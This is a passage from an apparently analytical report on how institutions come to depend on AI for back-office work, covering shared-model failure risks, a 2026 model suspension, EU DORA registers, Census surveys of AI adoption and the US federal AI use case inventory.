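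Institutions could also lose backup suppliers if their AI systems make similar judgements. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of the same applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would get no interview anywhere. When each firm ranked them with a randomly chosen language model, the share was around 20%. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, and the firms would be right to reject them. But if software at 20 hospital groups consistently ranked the same glove manufacturers low, some of those manufacturers might close, leaving the groups with fewer alternatives when a preferred supplier failed.

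There may be a simple remedy for some tasks. *Monoculture Robust Learning* cites research showing that many problems have several equally accurate models that give different answers in individual cases. If demand forecasting is such a problem, hospital groups could use different forecasting models without losing accuracy. This will probably be easier with small models trained on each group's own orders than with general language models. A second language model is still useful as a backup when the first goes offline, but it is a poor check on the first one's errors.

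### What happened when systems stopped

Southwest Airlines' crisis of December 2022 involved older scheduling software rather than modern AI. A winter storm forced airlines across the United States to cancel thousands of flights, and most recovered within a few days. Southwest's software could not reassign crews as fast as flights were cancelled, and the airline lost track of where many of its pilots and flight attendants were. Crews waited on hold for hours to report their locations while staff tried to rebuild the assignments by hand. Southwest cut its schedule by about two thirds for several days to get people and aircraft back into position, and it resumed normal operations on 30 December. The airline cancelled 16,900 flights and stranded more than two million passengers, according to the US Department of Transportation, which later imposed a $140 million penalty.

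The airline's schedulers still knew how to match a crew to a flight, but they could not do it for thousands of crews at once. An institution can therefore keep its manual skill and still be dependent if it no longer has enough people to use that skill at the necessary volume. Concentration played little part, since this was one company's failure and passengers could sometimes switch to other airlines.

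On Friday 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, over what ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) describes as cybersecurity concerns. The order also covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, so the company said it had to disable both models for all customers, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). Customers had almost no warning. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that the directive arrived that afternoon, and the models were offline by evening. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began to restore access on 1 July, 19 days after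 the models went offline.

The timing probably limited the damage. Anthropic had released Fable widely only that week and had kept Mythos to a small group, so few institutions could have rebuilt their purchasing around either model. The order named only those two models, so customers could presumably return to Anthropic's older models or use another company's. But AP and Xinhua give no figures for how many customers lost access, how many switched, how long switching took or how much worse the replacements were. Anthropic could have seen traffic move to its older models, and its competitors could have seen new customers arrive, but neither appears to have published such data. The episode is good evidence that a provider can withdraw a model within hours for reasons unrelated to engineering, but it is weak evidence of how much or how little customers depended on the models, because nobody measured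 what they could no longer do.

Short outages are better suited to measurement because they recur. In a working paper cited by the Financial Stability Board, Cheng, Lin and Zhao compared stock trading during ChatGPT outages with trading at other times. They found robust associations between the outages and trading volume, the variability of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices. This suggests that some investors had no immediate substitute, although it is not evidence of how they would cope with losing the service for a month.

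Researchers could study back offices in the same way, by comparing the times of an AI provider's outages with the time stamps on an institution's orders or invoices. If invoices pile up during each outage, the institution depends on the service over a period of hours. If they don't, either staff coped or the invoices never went through that provider. The method could also reveal hidden dependence, since an institution might notice its orders slowing down during an outage at a company it has never heard of.

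### What financial supervisors record

Financial supervisors in the European Union probably have the most systematic data on technology suppliers. Since 17 January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with outside technology providers. According to the European Banking Authority's *Preparations for reporting of DORA registers of information*, firms use the registers to monitor their own risks, national authorities use them for supervision, and the European authorities use them to identify providers that are critical to the whole sector.

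The registers' templates cover contracts, supply chains and assessments of critical functions, according to regalert.today's *Final Report on Draft Implementing Technical Standards on Register of Information* (2024). For services that support critical functions, firms must also state how easily they could replace the provider and whether they have an exit plan. These questions come much closer to measuring dependence than a survey question about whether a firm uses AI.

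National authorities had to send the first registers to the European authorities by 30 April 2025, according to ESMA's *The ESAs announce timeline to collect information* (2024). The European authorities used them to draw up a list of critical providers, which they published on 18 November 2025. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) counts 19 companies on the list, including large cloud providers, data centre operators, network companies and suppliers of specialist financial technology. These companies now face direct European oversight. The registers go to supervisors rather than the public, so outside researchers can see the list but can't calculate a Herfindahl index from it.

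A larger limitation is that DORA covers technology in general. A bank's contract for accounting software belongs in the register whether or not the software includes AI, and a vendor that later enables an AI feature by default may not need a new contract. The Financial Stability Board also notes that institutions often use pre-trained models without a formal contract. A bank that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers may therefore have no model supplier to list. This use carries less risk of sudden withdrawal, since the bank keeps its copy. Government AI inventories do list AI systems, but they do not show the whole chain of suppliers behind them.

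The board has proposed AI-specific indicators. For concentration, it suggests counting the critical AI services that rely on one provider or on several closely connected ones. For substitutability, it suggests estimating the cost and time needed to switch. It also suggests measuring indirect exposure by the share of purchased applications that rely on AI, and counting the systemically important firms whose critical operations use outside AI services. A hospital regulator could apply nearly all of these indicators to hospitals instead of financial institutions.

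Few authorities collect such data yet. The board surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and from one international organisation. Many authorities asked firms about outside AI suppliers, but only a few asked which uses were critical, and the board found little evidence that anyone was examining substitutability in depth. Fewer than half collected monitoring data every year, and none collected it more often. The answers about critical uses tend to rely on firms' own assessments, and managers who have never worked without a system can only guess how long they could manage without it.

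### Switch-off exercises and recovery time

An institution can measure how well it would cope without an AI system by switching the system off. In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board consulted on sound practices for AI in finance. The consultation describes exit strategies for important AI uses, which may rely on another provider or on continuing the service manually, and mechanisms for moving a system gradually from autonomous to human operation. It also suggests that financial firms explore joint scenario tests with their AI providers. In October, DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reported on the 12-step framework that followed the consultation.

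To be useful, an exercise in working without the AI has to last long enough to cause difficulty. Staff can postpone most purchasing work for two hours, and can manage two days on overtime, so a short test may show only that people are willing to work late. The exercise should also fall in an ordinary or busy week, with little notice, so that staff can't prepare for it. To avoid running out of gloves, a hospital group could keep the AI running but hide its output from staff while they place the orders by hand, and step in if they were about to cause a shortage. The group would record what share of the normal volume staff handled, how many errors they made and how long they took to catch up.

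Catching up often takes longer than the interruption. Suppose that the group receives 400 invoices a day, that staff can process 250 by hand, and that the software can process 500 when it works. A 19-day interruption, like the one in June 2026, would leave a backlog of 19 × 150, or 2,850 invoices. Once the software returns, it can process only 100 more invoices a day than arrive, so clearing the backlog takes another four weeks. If staff have lost so much skill that they can process only 100 a day, the backlog reaches 5,700 and takes eight weeks to clear. An institution could shorten its recovery by training staff or by paying for spare software capacity, but only the training would help during the interruption.

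Testing a switch to another provider's model requires a separate exercise. The group may find that a second model can start reading its contracts within an hour but takes a month to connect to its accounting system. Repeating both exercises every year would show whether dependence is increasing.

Most of the tests that financial firms discuss concern attacks rather than the loss of AI. In 2026, the Cross-Market Operational Resilience Group, a British industry and government group, added AI scenarios to its library for such tests. The Financial Stability Board describes one in which criminals use AI agents to create fake staff accounts and commit fraud. This is worth testing, but a bank could pass and still be unable to process a payment without its AI provider. The board's chair, Andrew Bailey, has since asked firms and technology providers to "prepare for more severe scenarios involving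 simultaneous disruption across multiple ..." (quoted in Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*).

### How AI can help institutions absorb shocks

AI can also make institutions more resilient. A solver that can rebuild a plan in minutes is most valuable when a port closes or a third of the nurses are ill, and a language model like the one at Microsoft could help planners compare the options quickly. Faster scheduling software might have ended Southwest's crisis days earlier. Financial firms that worry about AI providers also use AI to strengthen their operational and cyber resilience, according to Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption*.

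A large provider may also fail less often than the systems it replaces. The Financial Stability Board lists better cyber and operational resilience among the possible benefits of relying on well-resourced outside firms. In the example of the 100 hospital groups, a shared supplier with a 0.1% chance of failure would reduce the expected number of failures from 1 to 0.1. If every failure did the same harm, sharing that supplier would be better.

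But simultaneous failures are often worse than separate ones. A hospital that runs out of gloves can borrow from its neighbour unless the neighbour has run out too. Suppose that, roughly, the harm grows with the square of the number of groups that fail together. The expected harm is then about 2 units a year with independent suppliers and 100 units with one equally reliable shared supplier. To match the independent suppliers, the shared supplier would have to be about 50 times as reliable, with a 0.02% chance of failure. The exact figure depends on how harm is assumed to grow, but some adjustment is necessary wherever institutions rely on each other as a reserve.

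A forecasting model that has learned from ordinary winters may also be least accurate in an unusual one, when the hospital group most needs it. Solvers are less prone to this problem because they work from constraints that people can change, though they still need correct information about stock and staff. AI planning therefore probably helps most with disruptions that resemble past ones or that planners can describe to the system, such as a closed road. It is less likely to help when the disruption is new or affects the AI system itself.

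Researchers could test whether AI planning improves resilience by comparing similar hospital groups with and without it during the same shortage, and recording how long each took to restore normal supplies. They would also have to count AI outages. Otherwise the results would include the port closures when AI helped but omit the weeks when it was unavailable, which would overstate its benefit.

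## Surveys of firms and workers

Most published figures on AI in business come from surveys, in which one person reports on a whole firm or workers report on themselves. The advantage of surveys over the other sources is that they can reach firms of every size and industry, including those that use no AI. But the answers depend on what respondents know and how they understand the question. People know they have used AI when they ask a chatbot to write an advertisement, but they may approve an order without knowing how the software arrived at the quantity.

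### How the US Census Bureau surveys firms

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is one of the largest regular surveys. The bureau divides a sample of about 1.2 million businesses into six panels and sends a questionnaire to a different panel every two weeks, so each business receives it every 12 weeks for a year. The questionnaire takes about 20 minutes, and the bureau encourages estimates (U.S. Census Bureau, *Business Trends and Outlook Survey*, 2025). One response covers all of a business's domestic locations, subsidiaries and divisions, so the person answering for a hospital group might work in finance and never have seen the storeroom's ordering screen.

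The regular questionnaire for the U.S. Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asks whether the business used AI in any function during the previous two weeks. To collect more detail, the bureau added an AI supplement from 17 November 2025 to 8 February 2026 (*Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release*, 2026). Each panel received the supplement once during those 12 weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), which analyses the results, reports that about 117,000 businesses responded, a response rate of around 10%.

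With so many answers, random sampling error is small. A national figure of 18% would have a margin of error of roughly 0.2 percentage points in a simple random sample of this size. The 90% that did not respond are a bigger concern. If 18% of respondents use AI but only 12% of the others do, the true rate is 12.6%, and if 24% of the others do, it is 23.4%. Statisticians can adjust for low response among small builders, for example, but not easily for managers who are too busy both to answer surveys and to try new software.

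The survey also omits some large logistics operations, including railroads and the US Postal Service, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026).

### Which functions use AI

In the supplement, 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function. This firm-weighted figure counts each firm once. The employment-weighted figure, which counts each firm in proportion to its staff, was 32%.

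Suppose a town has nine clinics with 10 staff each and one hospital group with 910 staff, and only the hospital group uses AI. The firm-weighted rate is 10%, because one employer in ten uses AI. The employment-weighted rate is 91%, because 910 of the 1,000 staff work for that employer. If only 50 of those 910 use AI themselves, a survey of all 1,000 workers would find a rate of 5%. All three figures are correct, but none of them shows what the AI is used for, such as ordering gloves or drafting the newsletter.

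The bureau listed 15 functions and asked firms whether they had used AI in each over the previous six months. Among the firms that used AI, 52% used it in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development, and 41% in information technology. Bonney and colleagues name distribution, production and sourcing as the functions in which firms were least likely to use it. Since sourcing ranked below information technology, fewer than 41% of AI users, or fewer than about 7% of all firms, reported AI in "Sourcing, supply chains, and purchasing". Among AI users, 57% used it in three functions or fewer.

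The list's categories do not exactly match back-office tasks. Invoicing presumably belongs under finance and accounting, along with budgets and tax, but payroll could go there or under human resources. Staff scheduling has no category, so the supplement has no figure for it. A hospital that builds its rosters with AI might report this under human resources, management or the provision of services.

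The supplement's closest measure of delegation is a question about whether AI performed tasks that employees used to do. Of the firms that used AI, 66% reported only that it supplemented employees' tasks, so at most 34% can have replaced any. Among firms that did replace tasks, 71% replaced only a small number. Multiplying 34% by the remaining 29% shows that AI had taken over a moderate or large number of employees' tasks in at most 10% of firms that used it, or about 1.8% of all firms.

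Delegation could still be more common than that. Walmart's chatbot negotiates with small suppliers that its buyers had no time for, so Walmart could truthfully report that the AI does a new task rather than one that employees used to do. A forecasting model that replaces a fixed reorder rule would count as replacing software, which the bureau covers in a separate question. The survey could also overstate delegation, because an AI that does a clerk's old task may still need the clerk's approval. The limit also gives every firm equal weight, so Walmart counts the same as a corner shop.

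Bonney and colleagues also found that firms using AI in more functions were more likely to report that it had reduced employment. Workers' own use of AI had no significant link with job losses once the researchers accounted for use in functions and for investment in operations. This may mean that AI built into a firm's processes replaces more work than a chatbot that workers use themselves, although firms that already plan to cut jobs may also be more likely to redesign their processes. Only 2% of firms reported that AI had reduced employment.

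Overall AI use has grown since the supplement, reaching 25.0% of firms in the two weeks to 1 November 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's tabulation of the Census data. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged six surveys to early October and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21% to 24% in each size group below 50 employees. The regular question does not separate business functions, so it is unclear how much of the growth was in purchasing or finance.

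### How wording changes the result

Until November 2025, the U.S. Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". The bureau wanted to exclude simple tasks such as drafting emails, according to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). This wording also excluded much of the back office. EIG, an American research organisation, gives the example of using AI to organise accounting or tax information.

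EIG reports that the AI use rate under the old wording rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. In November the Census Bureau changed the question to ask about "any of its business functions", and the rate was 17.3%. Real growth probably explains little of the jump, because the old rate had been rising by only about a quarter of a percentage point a month. The two series therefore can't be joined to measure growth.

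The size of the jump in each industry suggests where the old question missed AI use. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, Allen (2026) reports that the rate rose by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing, where it went up 7.5 percentage points, from about 5% to 12%. Many manufacturers apparently used AI in their offices but not in making their products. That difference matters less for a law firm, whose product is research and writing. These figures are good evidence that the old question missed office work, but they don't show whether manufacturers used AI for purchasing or advertising.

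The bureau changed the wording again in October 2026, after an executive order renamed AI. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" and explains that this is the new name for AI. Willison's quotations show that the examples also changed, from technologies such as machine learning and voice recognition to mostly applications, including forecasting and pricing. The unfamiliar name might lead some respondents to answer no, while the new examples might remind others of software they had forgotten.

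There is no clear sign so far that the wording change affected the overall rate. According to Kent Applied, the rate was 24.6% in the last survey before the change, then 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two. These movements are smaller than the 1.4-point fall between two surveys early in the year, when the wording stayed the same. However, more respondents may now be unsure whether their business uses AI. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that 13.9% did not know after the change, while Allen gives 10% to 11% for late 2025. According to the article, nobody has established a link between this difference and the new name.

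### Why estimates range from 18% to 78%

Allen compares the Census survey with two others from late 2025. The Real-Time Population Survey asks workers whether they use generative AI for their jobs, and it typically receives 5,000 to 6,000 responses. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty asks executives which AI technologies their firms use, and 1,032 answered. The table also includes the employment-weighted Census figure from Bonney and colleagues.

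| Survey | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Firms using AI, firm-weighted | 18% |
| Census Bureau | Firms using AI, employment-weighted | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers using generative AI for their jobs | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Firms using language models, employment-weighted | 54% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Firms using any AI, each respondent counted equally | 69% |
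| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Firms using any AI, employment-weighted | 78% |

Allen thinks the gap most likely comes mainly from differences in samples and units. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of US firms but employ 56% of the workforce, and they are the most likely to use AI. About 90% of the Census respondents had fewer than 50 employees, compared with 38% of the firms in the executive survey. The smaller share of small firms in the executive survey also explains why its result is so high even when each respondent counts equally.

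The employment-weighted Census figure, published a month after Allen's note, suggests that this explanation accounts for less of the gap than it seems to. Weighting the Census answers by employment raises the result from 18% to 32%, which narrows the gap from 60 points to 46. That gap remains even though both surveys now give large firms their full weight. In May 2026, only 37% of firms with at least 250 employees reported using AI in the Census survey, so giving that group more weight could not bring the total close to 78%.

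Differences between the questions probably explain much of the rest. Census respondents answer a single question about AI. Executives see a list of seven categories, including robotics, data processing with machine learning and text generation with language models, and a firm counts as a user if it uses any of them. A list can remind people of software that they don't usually think of as AI. The results support this explanation. Firms that use language models employ 54% of the workforce, and firms that reported only other kinds of AI, which could include demand forecasting as well as factory robots, employ another 24%.

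Allen also suggests that Census respondents may report only substantial use, because the bureau originally designed its question to capture that. Executives may be counting much smaller uses. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. But the executives' own use averaged only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes adoption at US firms as "widespread but shallow". A large majority of workers can therefore work at firms that use AI, even if AI does little in most of those firms.

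Another possible cause is that executives know more about their firms than the people who answer the Census survey. But if every Census respondent who answered "do not know" in late 2025 had been at a firm using AI, the survey's rate of AI use would have risen only to about 29%. Employees may also use AI without telling their managers, although Allen doubts that this explains much, given that executives already report such high rates. Executives may also inflate their answers because they feel pressure to appear up to date, but Allen says more research is needed to learn whether this matters.

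Surveys of workers avoid some of these problems, since workers know what they type into a chatbot. These surveys can also measure how often workers use generative AI. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 35% of workers had used it for their jobs at least once in the previous week, but only 12% had used it every day. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) uses a nationally representative survey to examine what workers do with it.

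But worker surveys are poorly suited to measuring delegation, because AI can do delegated work without any worker using it. Suppose five clerks at a hospital group use a chatbot to compare suppliers, and the group then replaces four of them with an agent that places the orders itself. AI now does more of the purchasing, but the number of clerks who use AI has fallen from five to one at most. A decline in workers' use of AI could therefore mean either that an institution is relying on AI less or that its AI no longer needs anyone to operate it.

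Firms could answer more informative questions. *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), from the British government's Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, used 3,503 telephone interviews with businesses, conducted from January to April. It covers which business areas use AI, how important firms consider their AI tools, and what human input or oversight there is. The last two topics are closer to dependence and control than a question about use. Even so, a manager can describe the firm's policy on oversight more easily than what happens when staff are busy. Amazon's policy allowed managers to override the purchasing algorithms, but they were reluctant to do so.

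### How well firms predict their own use

Firms' plans could give early warning of where AI will spread. The Census Bureau asks businesses whether they expect to use AI in the next six months, so researchers can compare the answers with actual use six months later. Highfill and Samuels did this for 2023 to 2026 in *AI Expectations and Outcomes* (July 2026). At first, AI use grew more slowly than firms expected, then faster, and more recently at close to the expected rate. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' summary of the paper, *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, reports that predictions were within 2 percentage points of actual use on average, but that accuracy varied greatly between industries.

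An error of 2 percentage points is large when few firms use AI. Under the old wording, the national rate rose by about 1.6 points every six months, so a forecast of no change would usually have been within 2 points as well. Growth rates show the errors more clearly. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%, according to TechInformed.

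Firms' later forecasts were more accurate. TechInformed reports that in the fourth quarter of 2025 just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% reported using it in the second quarter of 2026. A forecast of no change would have been off by more than 3 percentage points. Firms may since have become too cautious. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share expecting to use AI ranged from 20% to 23%, but the actual rate had reached 25% by the beginning of November.

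A forecast of the total can also be accurate when many individual firms are wrong. Suppose that 20 firms in 100 expect to use AI, but only 14 of them do, while seven of the other 80 start using it. The forecast of 20 is close to the actual total of 21, but 13 firms were wrong about themselves. The Census Bureau surveys the same businesses several times a year, so it could check for such errors by linking each firm's forecast to its later answer. The supplement also asked firms which functions they expected to use AI for, so the Bureau could check forecasts for purchasing the same way if it repeated the questions about functions.

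Firms' reasons for adopting AI are even less useful as forecasts. Highfill and Samuels compared the motives that early adopters gave for 2016 to 2018 with later production data for their industries. In industries where automating labour was a stronger motive, labour's contribution to growth did not decline significantly relative to other industries, according to TechInformed. The data were coarse, so some firms may have automated much of their work without it showing up in their industry's totals. But a firm's stated intention to automate purchasing is not evidence that it has done so.

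### Low adoption or hidden use

Respondents may not know about embedded AI, because it can arrive in a software update without any purchase or decision they would remember. Its output may also look like the older software's, since in both cases the clerk sees only whether an invoice matches.

Even respondents who know their software well may disagree about what counts as AI. The Census questionnaire defines AI as systems that perform tasks "normally requiring human intelligence", and includes predictive analytics, data analysis and decision-making systems. The constraint solver that built the rosters at Gilad's hospital would probably qualify, and a simple program that reorders gloves might too. But someone who associates AI with chatbots would report neither.

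The low figures for sourcing and distribution could therefore mean that few firms use AI there, or that many use it without reporting it. There is good evidence for the first explanation. Among firms whose workers used generative AI, the most common uses reported in the supplement were writing or editing (85%), searching for information (50%) and analysing documents (47%). These tasks are more central to marketing than to ordering stock. Retailers buy and move many goods, but their overall AI use rate was only about 14% in May 2026. Many firms also have little purchasing to automate, because 57% of US firms have fewer than five employees.

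The evidence for hidden use is less direct. Executives reported much more AI use when they saw a list of technologies, and manufacturers reported more than twice as much when the Census Bureau broadened its question beyond production. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) found that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026, about twice the Census rate, although its data come from customers of the corporate card company Ramp. These results suggest that the Census survey may miss some AI use overall. But this would explain why purchasing ranks so low only if respondents overlooked AI more often in purchasing than in marketing. That is plausible, because an AI-generated advertisement is easier to recognise than an AI-generated order quantity. However, marketing software can also contain hidden AI, for example to decide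 who sees an advertisement.

Polls from the procurement industry give very different rates of AI use. Nearly 100% of procurement leaders reported some use of AI in a poll by the consultancy ProcureAbility, according to Food Logistics' *Procurement Organizations Not “Fully Ready” to Leverage AI*. But *Procurement’s AI Adoption Gap in 2026*, from the procurement software company JAGGAER, cites research by the consultancy BCG in which only 35% of procurement teams had adopted AI. Such percentages mean little without the number of respondents and how the pollsters found them. Even with 100 randomly chosen teams, a result of 35% would have a margin of error of about nine points. People who answer a poll about procurement technology are also probably more interested in it than most. Procurement had the lowest adoption rate of the 13 functions in the BCG research, which agrees with the Census survey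 on this point.

The Census ranking is probably right about language models, because staff would usually notice using one to compare bids or write to suppliers. It is much less reliable for forecasting, supplier scores and invoice matching. Even if every respondent answered correctly, the ranking would be a poor guide to how much purchasing involves AI. If the few firms that use AI for purchasing include the largest retailers and manufacturers, AI could affect a large share of the money firms spend on supplies.

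The October 2026 rewording added forecasting and pricing as examples, providing a rough test of whether reminders would uncover unreported use. The reported rate did not jump. This is weak evidence against the idea that many respondents had forgotten about such software, but the confusing new name may have offset the effect of the examples.

The Census Bureau could run a better test by splitting a panel at random. It could ask half the firms whether they use AI in purchasing, and the other half whether any of their software learns from past records to forecast demand, rank suppliers or match invoices. If the second group reported much more use, AI that firms don't recognize in their software would explain the low figures better than low adoption would. Similar rates in both groups would be harder to interpret, because respondents who don't know how their software works would have to ask the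 vendor to answer either question correctly.

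## Government registers of AI systems

Under a government register, public bodies must look for their AI systems and publish a description of each, whereas a survey depends on what one respondent knows about a whole organisation. Outsiders can therefore at least learn what a system is for. The largest English-language example is probably the US federal AI use case inventory, a list of AI applications that agencies must compile and, with exceptions, publish. However, officials decide what to enter and how to label it, and the entries don't record how often staff follow a system's output.

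### How agencies compile the US inventory

A December 2020 executive order first required US federal agencies to list their AI uses, and Congress later wrote the requirement into law. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, issues the instructions and the form. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a use case as a specific scenario in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI for its work. Each entry therefore covers one purpose, so a product used for many purposes can appear many times.

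Agencies must include AI uses that are in development, on trial or in operation, and list discontinued uses as retired for one more year. They must also include embedded AI and AI that a third party runs for them. When in doubt about a use, they should report it. For the 2025 inventory, they had to send their lists to OMB by 22 December 2025 and post the publishable entries on their own websites by 28 January 2026. OMB then combined the lists into one file and released it in April.

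An agency may withhold an entry if publishing it would conflict with law or government policy. OMB does not let agencies withhold an entry because it is embarrassing or because the system has no contact with the public. Allowing the second reason would exempt most back-office systems. Agencies withheld the details of only 24 entries in 2025, according to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an outside group's reconstruction of OMB's data.

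On the form, agencies state what problem the AI should solve, what it produces, what type of AI it is, when it came into use, who built it and what data it relies on. For deployed uses they consider high-impact, they also answer questions about testing, monitoring, staff training, fail-safes and appeals. The form has no field for how many decisions the system makes, how much money they affect, whether a person approves each one or how often staff change the result. A "yes" to the fail-safe question does not show whether anyone has used the fail-safe. An entry can therefore show that an agency uses an AI system, and its description may suggest that the agency delegates decisions to it.

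### What the 2025 inventory contains

The 2025 inventory has 3,611 entries from 41 agencies, and 445 of those entries are high-impact. AI Analytics gives the number at each stage, and the remaining 338 have no stage reported.

| Stage | Entries |
|---|---|
| Pre-deployment | 1,479 |
| Pilot | 440 |
| Deployed | 1,040 |
| Retired | 314 |
| No stage reported | 338 |

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that nearly 60% of entries with a known stage were in pre-deployment or on trial. Excluding retired systems raises this share to 65%. Only 1,040 entries, or 29% of the total, definitely describe AI in regular operation. Global Government Forum's news report *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) combines deployed and piloted uses in a count of 1,818, which equals the number of deployed and pilot entries plus the 338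 that give no stage.

Most entries lack information on who developed the system. Among the more than 1,600 that include it, outside contractors worked on about 63% of the systems, and on 72% of those in full deployment. Projects that agencies have yet to deploy are split roughly evenly between contractors and in-house teams. Brookings suggests that newer projects may rely more on agencies' own staff, or that agencies may be able to build prototypes but need vendors to put them into service. The 72% figure is relevant to dependence because an agency may struggle to repair or replace a system that outsiders built, but it doesn't measure dependence, since staff might manage well without the system.

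The inventory is also a poor source for measuring supplier concentration. Agencies filled in the vendor field for only 115 of the 445 high-impact uses, according to AI Analytics' *The vendor field, exactly as agencies reported it*, and some of those answers are "AI Service Provider" or "Python", a programming language. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* found 102 uses of Microsoft's Copilot and 25 of Anthropic's Claude. The administration later ordered agencies to stop using Claude.

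Agencies assign a topic to each entry, which allows a rough count of back-office uses. In AI Analytics' tabulation, 90 of the 3,611 entries (2.5%) come under procurement and financial management, 79 under transportation and 424 under administrative functions. The tabulation has no separate topics for logistics or staff scheduling. Its 12 topics cover 2,865 entries, so the other 746 have some other label or none.

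Counting entries by these labels can include unrelated systems and miss relevant ones. Airport identity checks are listed under transportation, and three of the high-impact entries under procurement and financial management are financial models at the credit union regulator, including one for stress tests. The 90 entries are therefore not all purchasing systems. Agencies may also have listed purchasing tools under administrative functions or information technology, or left the topic blank.

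The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services for the whole government, so AI in civilian purchasing should be easiest to find there. GSA lists 49 individual uses for 2025 and labels 13 of them as procurement and financial management. Of those 13, seven are in pre-deployment, one is a pilot and five are deployed. The deployed systems classify past spending, check product photographs, flag tenders that may lack required wording, track the agency's strategy and answer questions about its property. According to their descriptions, none of them chooses a supplier or places an order.

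Other entries on the list belong to the back office despite their labels. A planned tool to extract data from invoices is listed under information technology, and one to sort contract documents under administrative functions. The only entry that GSA classifies as agentic is a planned customer-service system that would answer questions about orders and open a case when a delivery is wrong. A tool for predicting risks from suppliers is also in pre-deployment, although Open Contracting Partnership says the agency already uses machine learning to update vendors' risk profiles. These may be different tools, or one of the sources may be out of date.

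The GSA list is moderately good evidence that AI did not control much central civilian purchasing in 2025, because an agency that let AI choose suppliers would have had to describe that system. It is weaker evidence about AI inside commercial purchasing software, because the officials compiling the list may not have recognised it.

### Routine uses that share a single line

OMB considers it impractical for agencies to report every instance of AI in commercial software, so it lists 20 common uses that an agency may report once, however many of its offices have them. They include sorting incoming email, scheduling internal meetings, prioritising service-desk tickets, cataloguing storeroom items by image recognition, booking travel, drafting documents and writing code. An agency must still report any of these uses individually if it is high-impact.

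Suppose the hospital group buying gloves belonged to a federal agency. If AI catalogued the gloves in its storerooms and sorted its suppliers' emails, each use would add one line to the agency's list, whether it operated in one hospital or 100. Forecasting demand, ranking suppliers and matching invoices are not among the 20 uses, so each would need its own entry. The agency could list them only if it knew that its purchasing software used AI for them. Using AI to draw up staff rosters would also need its own entry, because the exemption for scheduling covers only meetings and appointments.

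Agencies publish the routine uses separately from the main inventory. The Department of Agriculture's list of individual uses is a 131 KB file, and its list of routine ones is 2.4 KB, according to USDA. The shorter file may well represent more daily activity, because a chatbot with 10,000 users can occupy one line while a prototype with three users needs its own entry. Eric Ueland, a deputy director of OMB, said that more than three quarters of the major agencies had reported deploying at least one big AI chatbot to 10,000 or more employees, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

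The Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* gives an estimated number of licences for each routine category, which is more informative than a single-line entry. The number of licences indicates how many employees could use a tool, but it doesn't measure how much of the work the tool does.

Most of these uses probably deserve little attention individually, but sorting email can matter because officials tend to deal first with what they see first. If AI regularly puts small suppliers' complaints at the bottom of the inbox, it influences which problems the purchasing office addresses, much like the palace eunuchs in Niu's example, and nobody could detect this from the inventory.

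The exemptions cause larger omissions. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies do not report, so the inventories miss some of the government's biggest purchasing and logistics operations. Civilian agencies leave out national security systems and most basic and applied research. Brookings adds that the inventories do not account for AI deployed by DOGE, the government's cost-cutting office.

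### The "principal basis" test

In the US inventory, the high-impact label comes closest to measuring control. A use qualifies if the AI's output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on a listed interest. These interests include civil rights, privacy, health and safety, critical infrastructure, valuable government property, and access to employment or critical government services. For high-impact uses, agencies must apply minimum safeguards, obtain a waiver, or stop using the AI.

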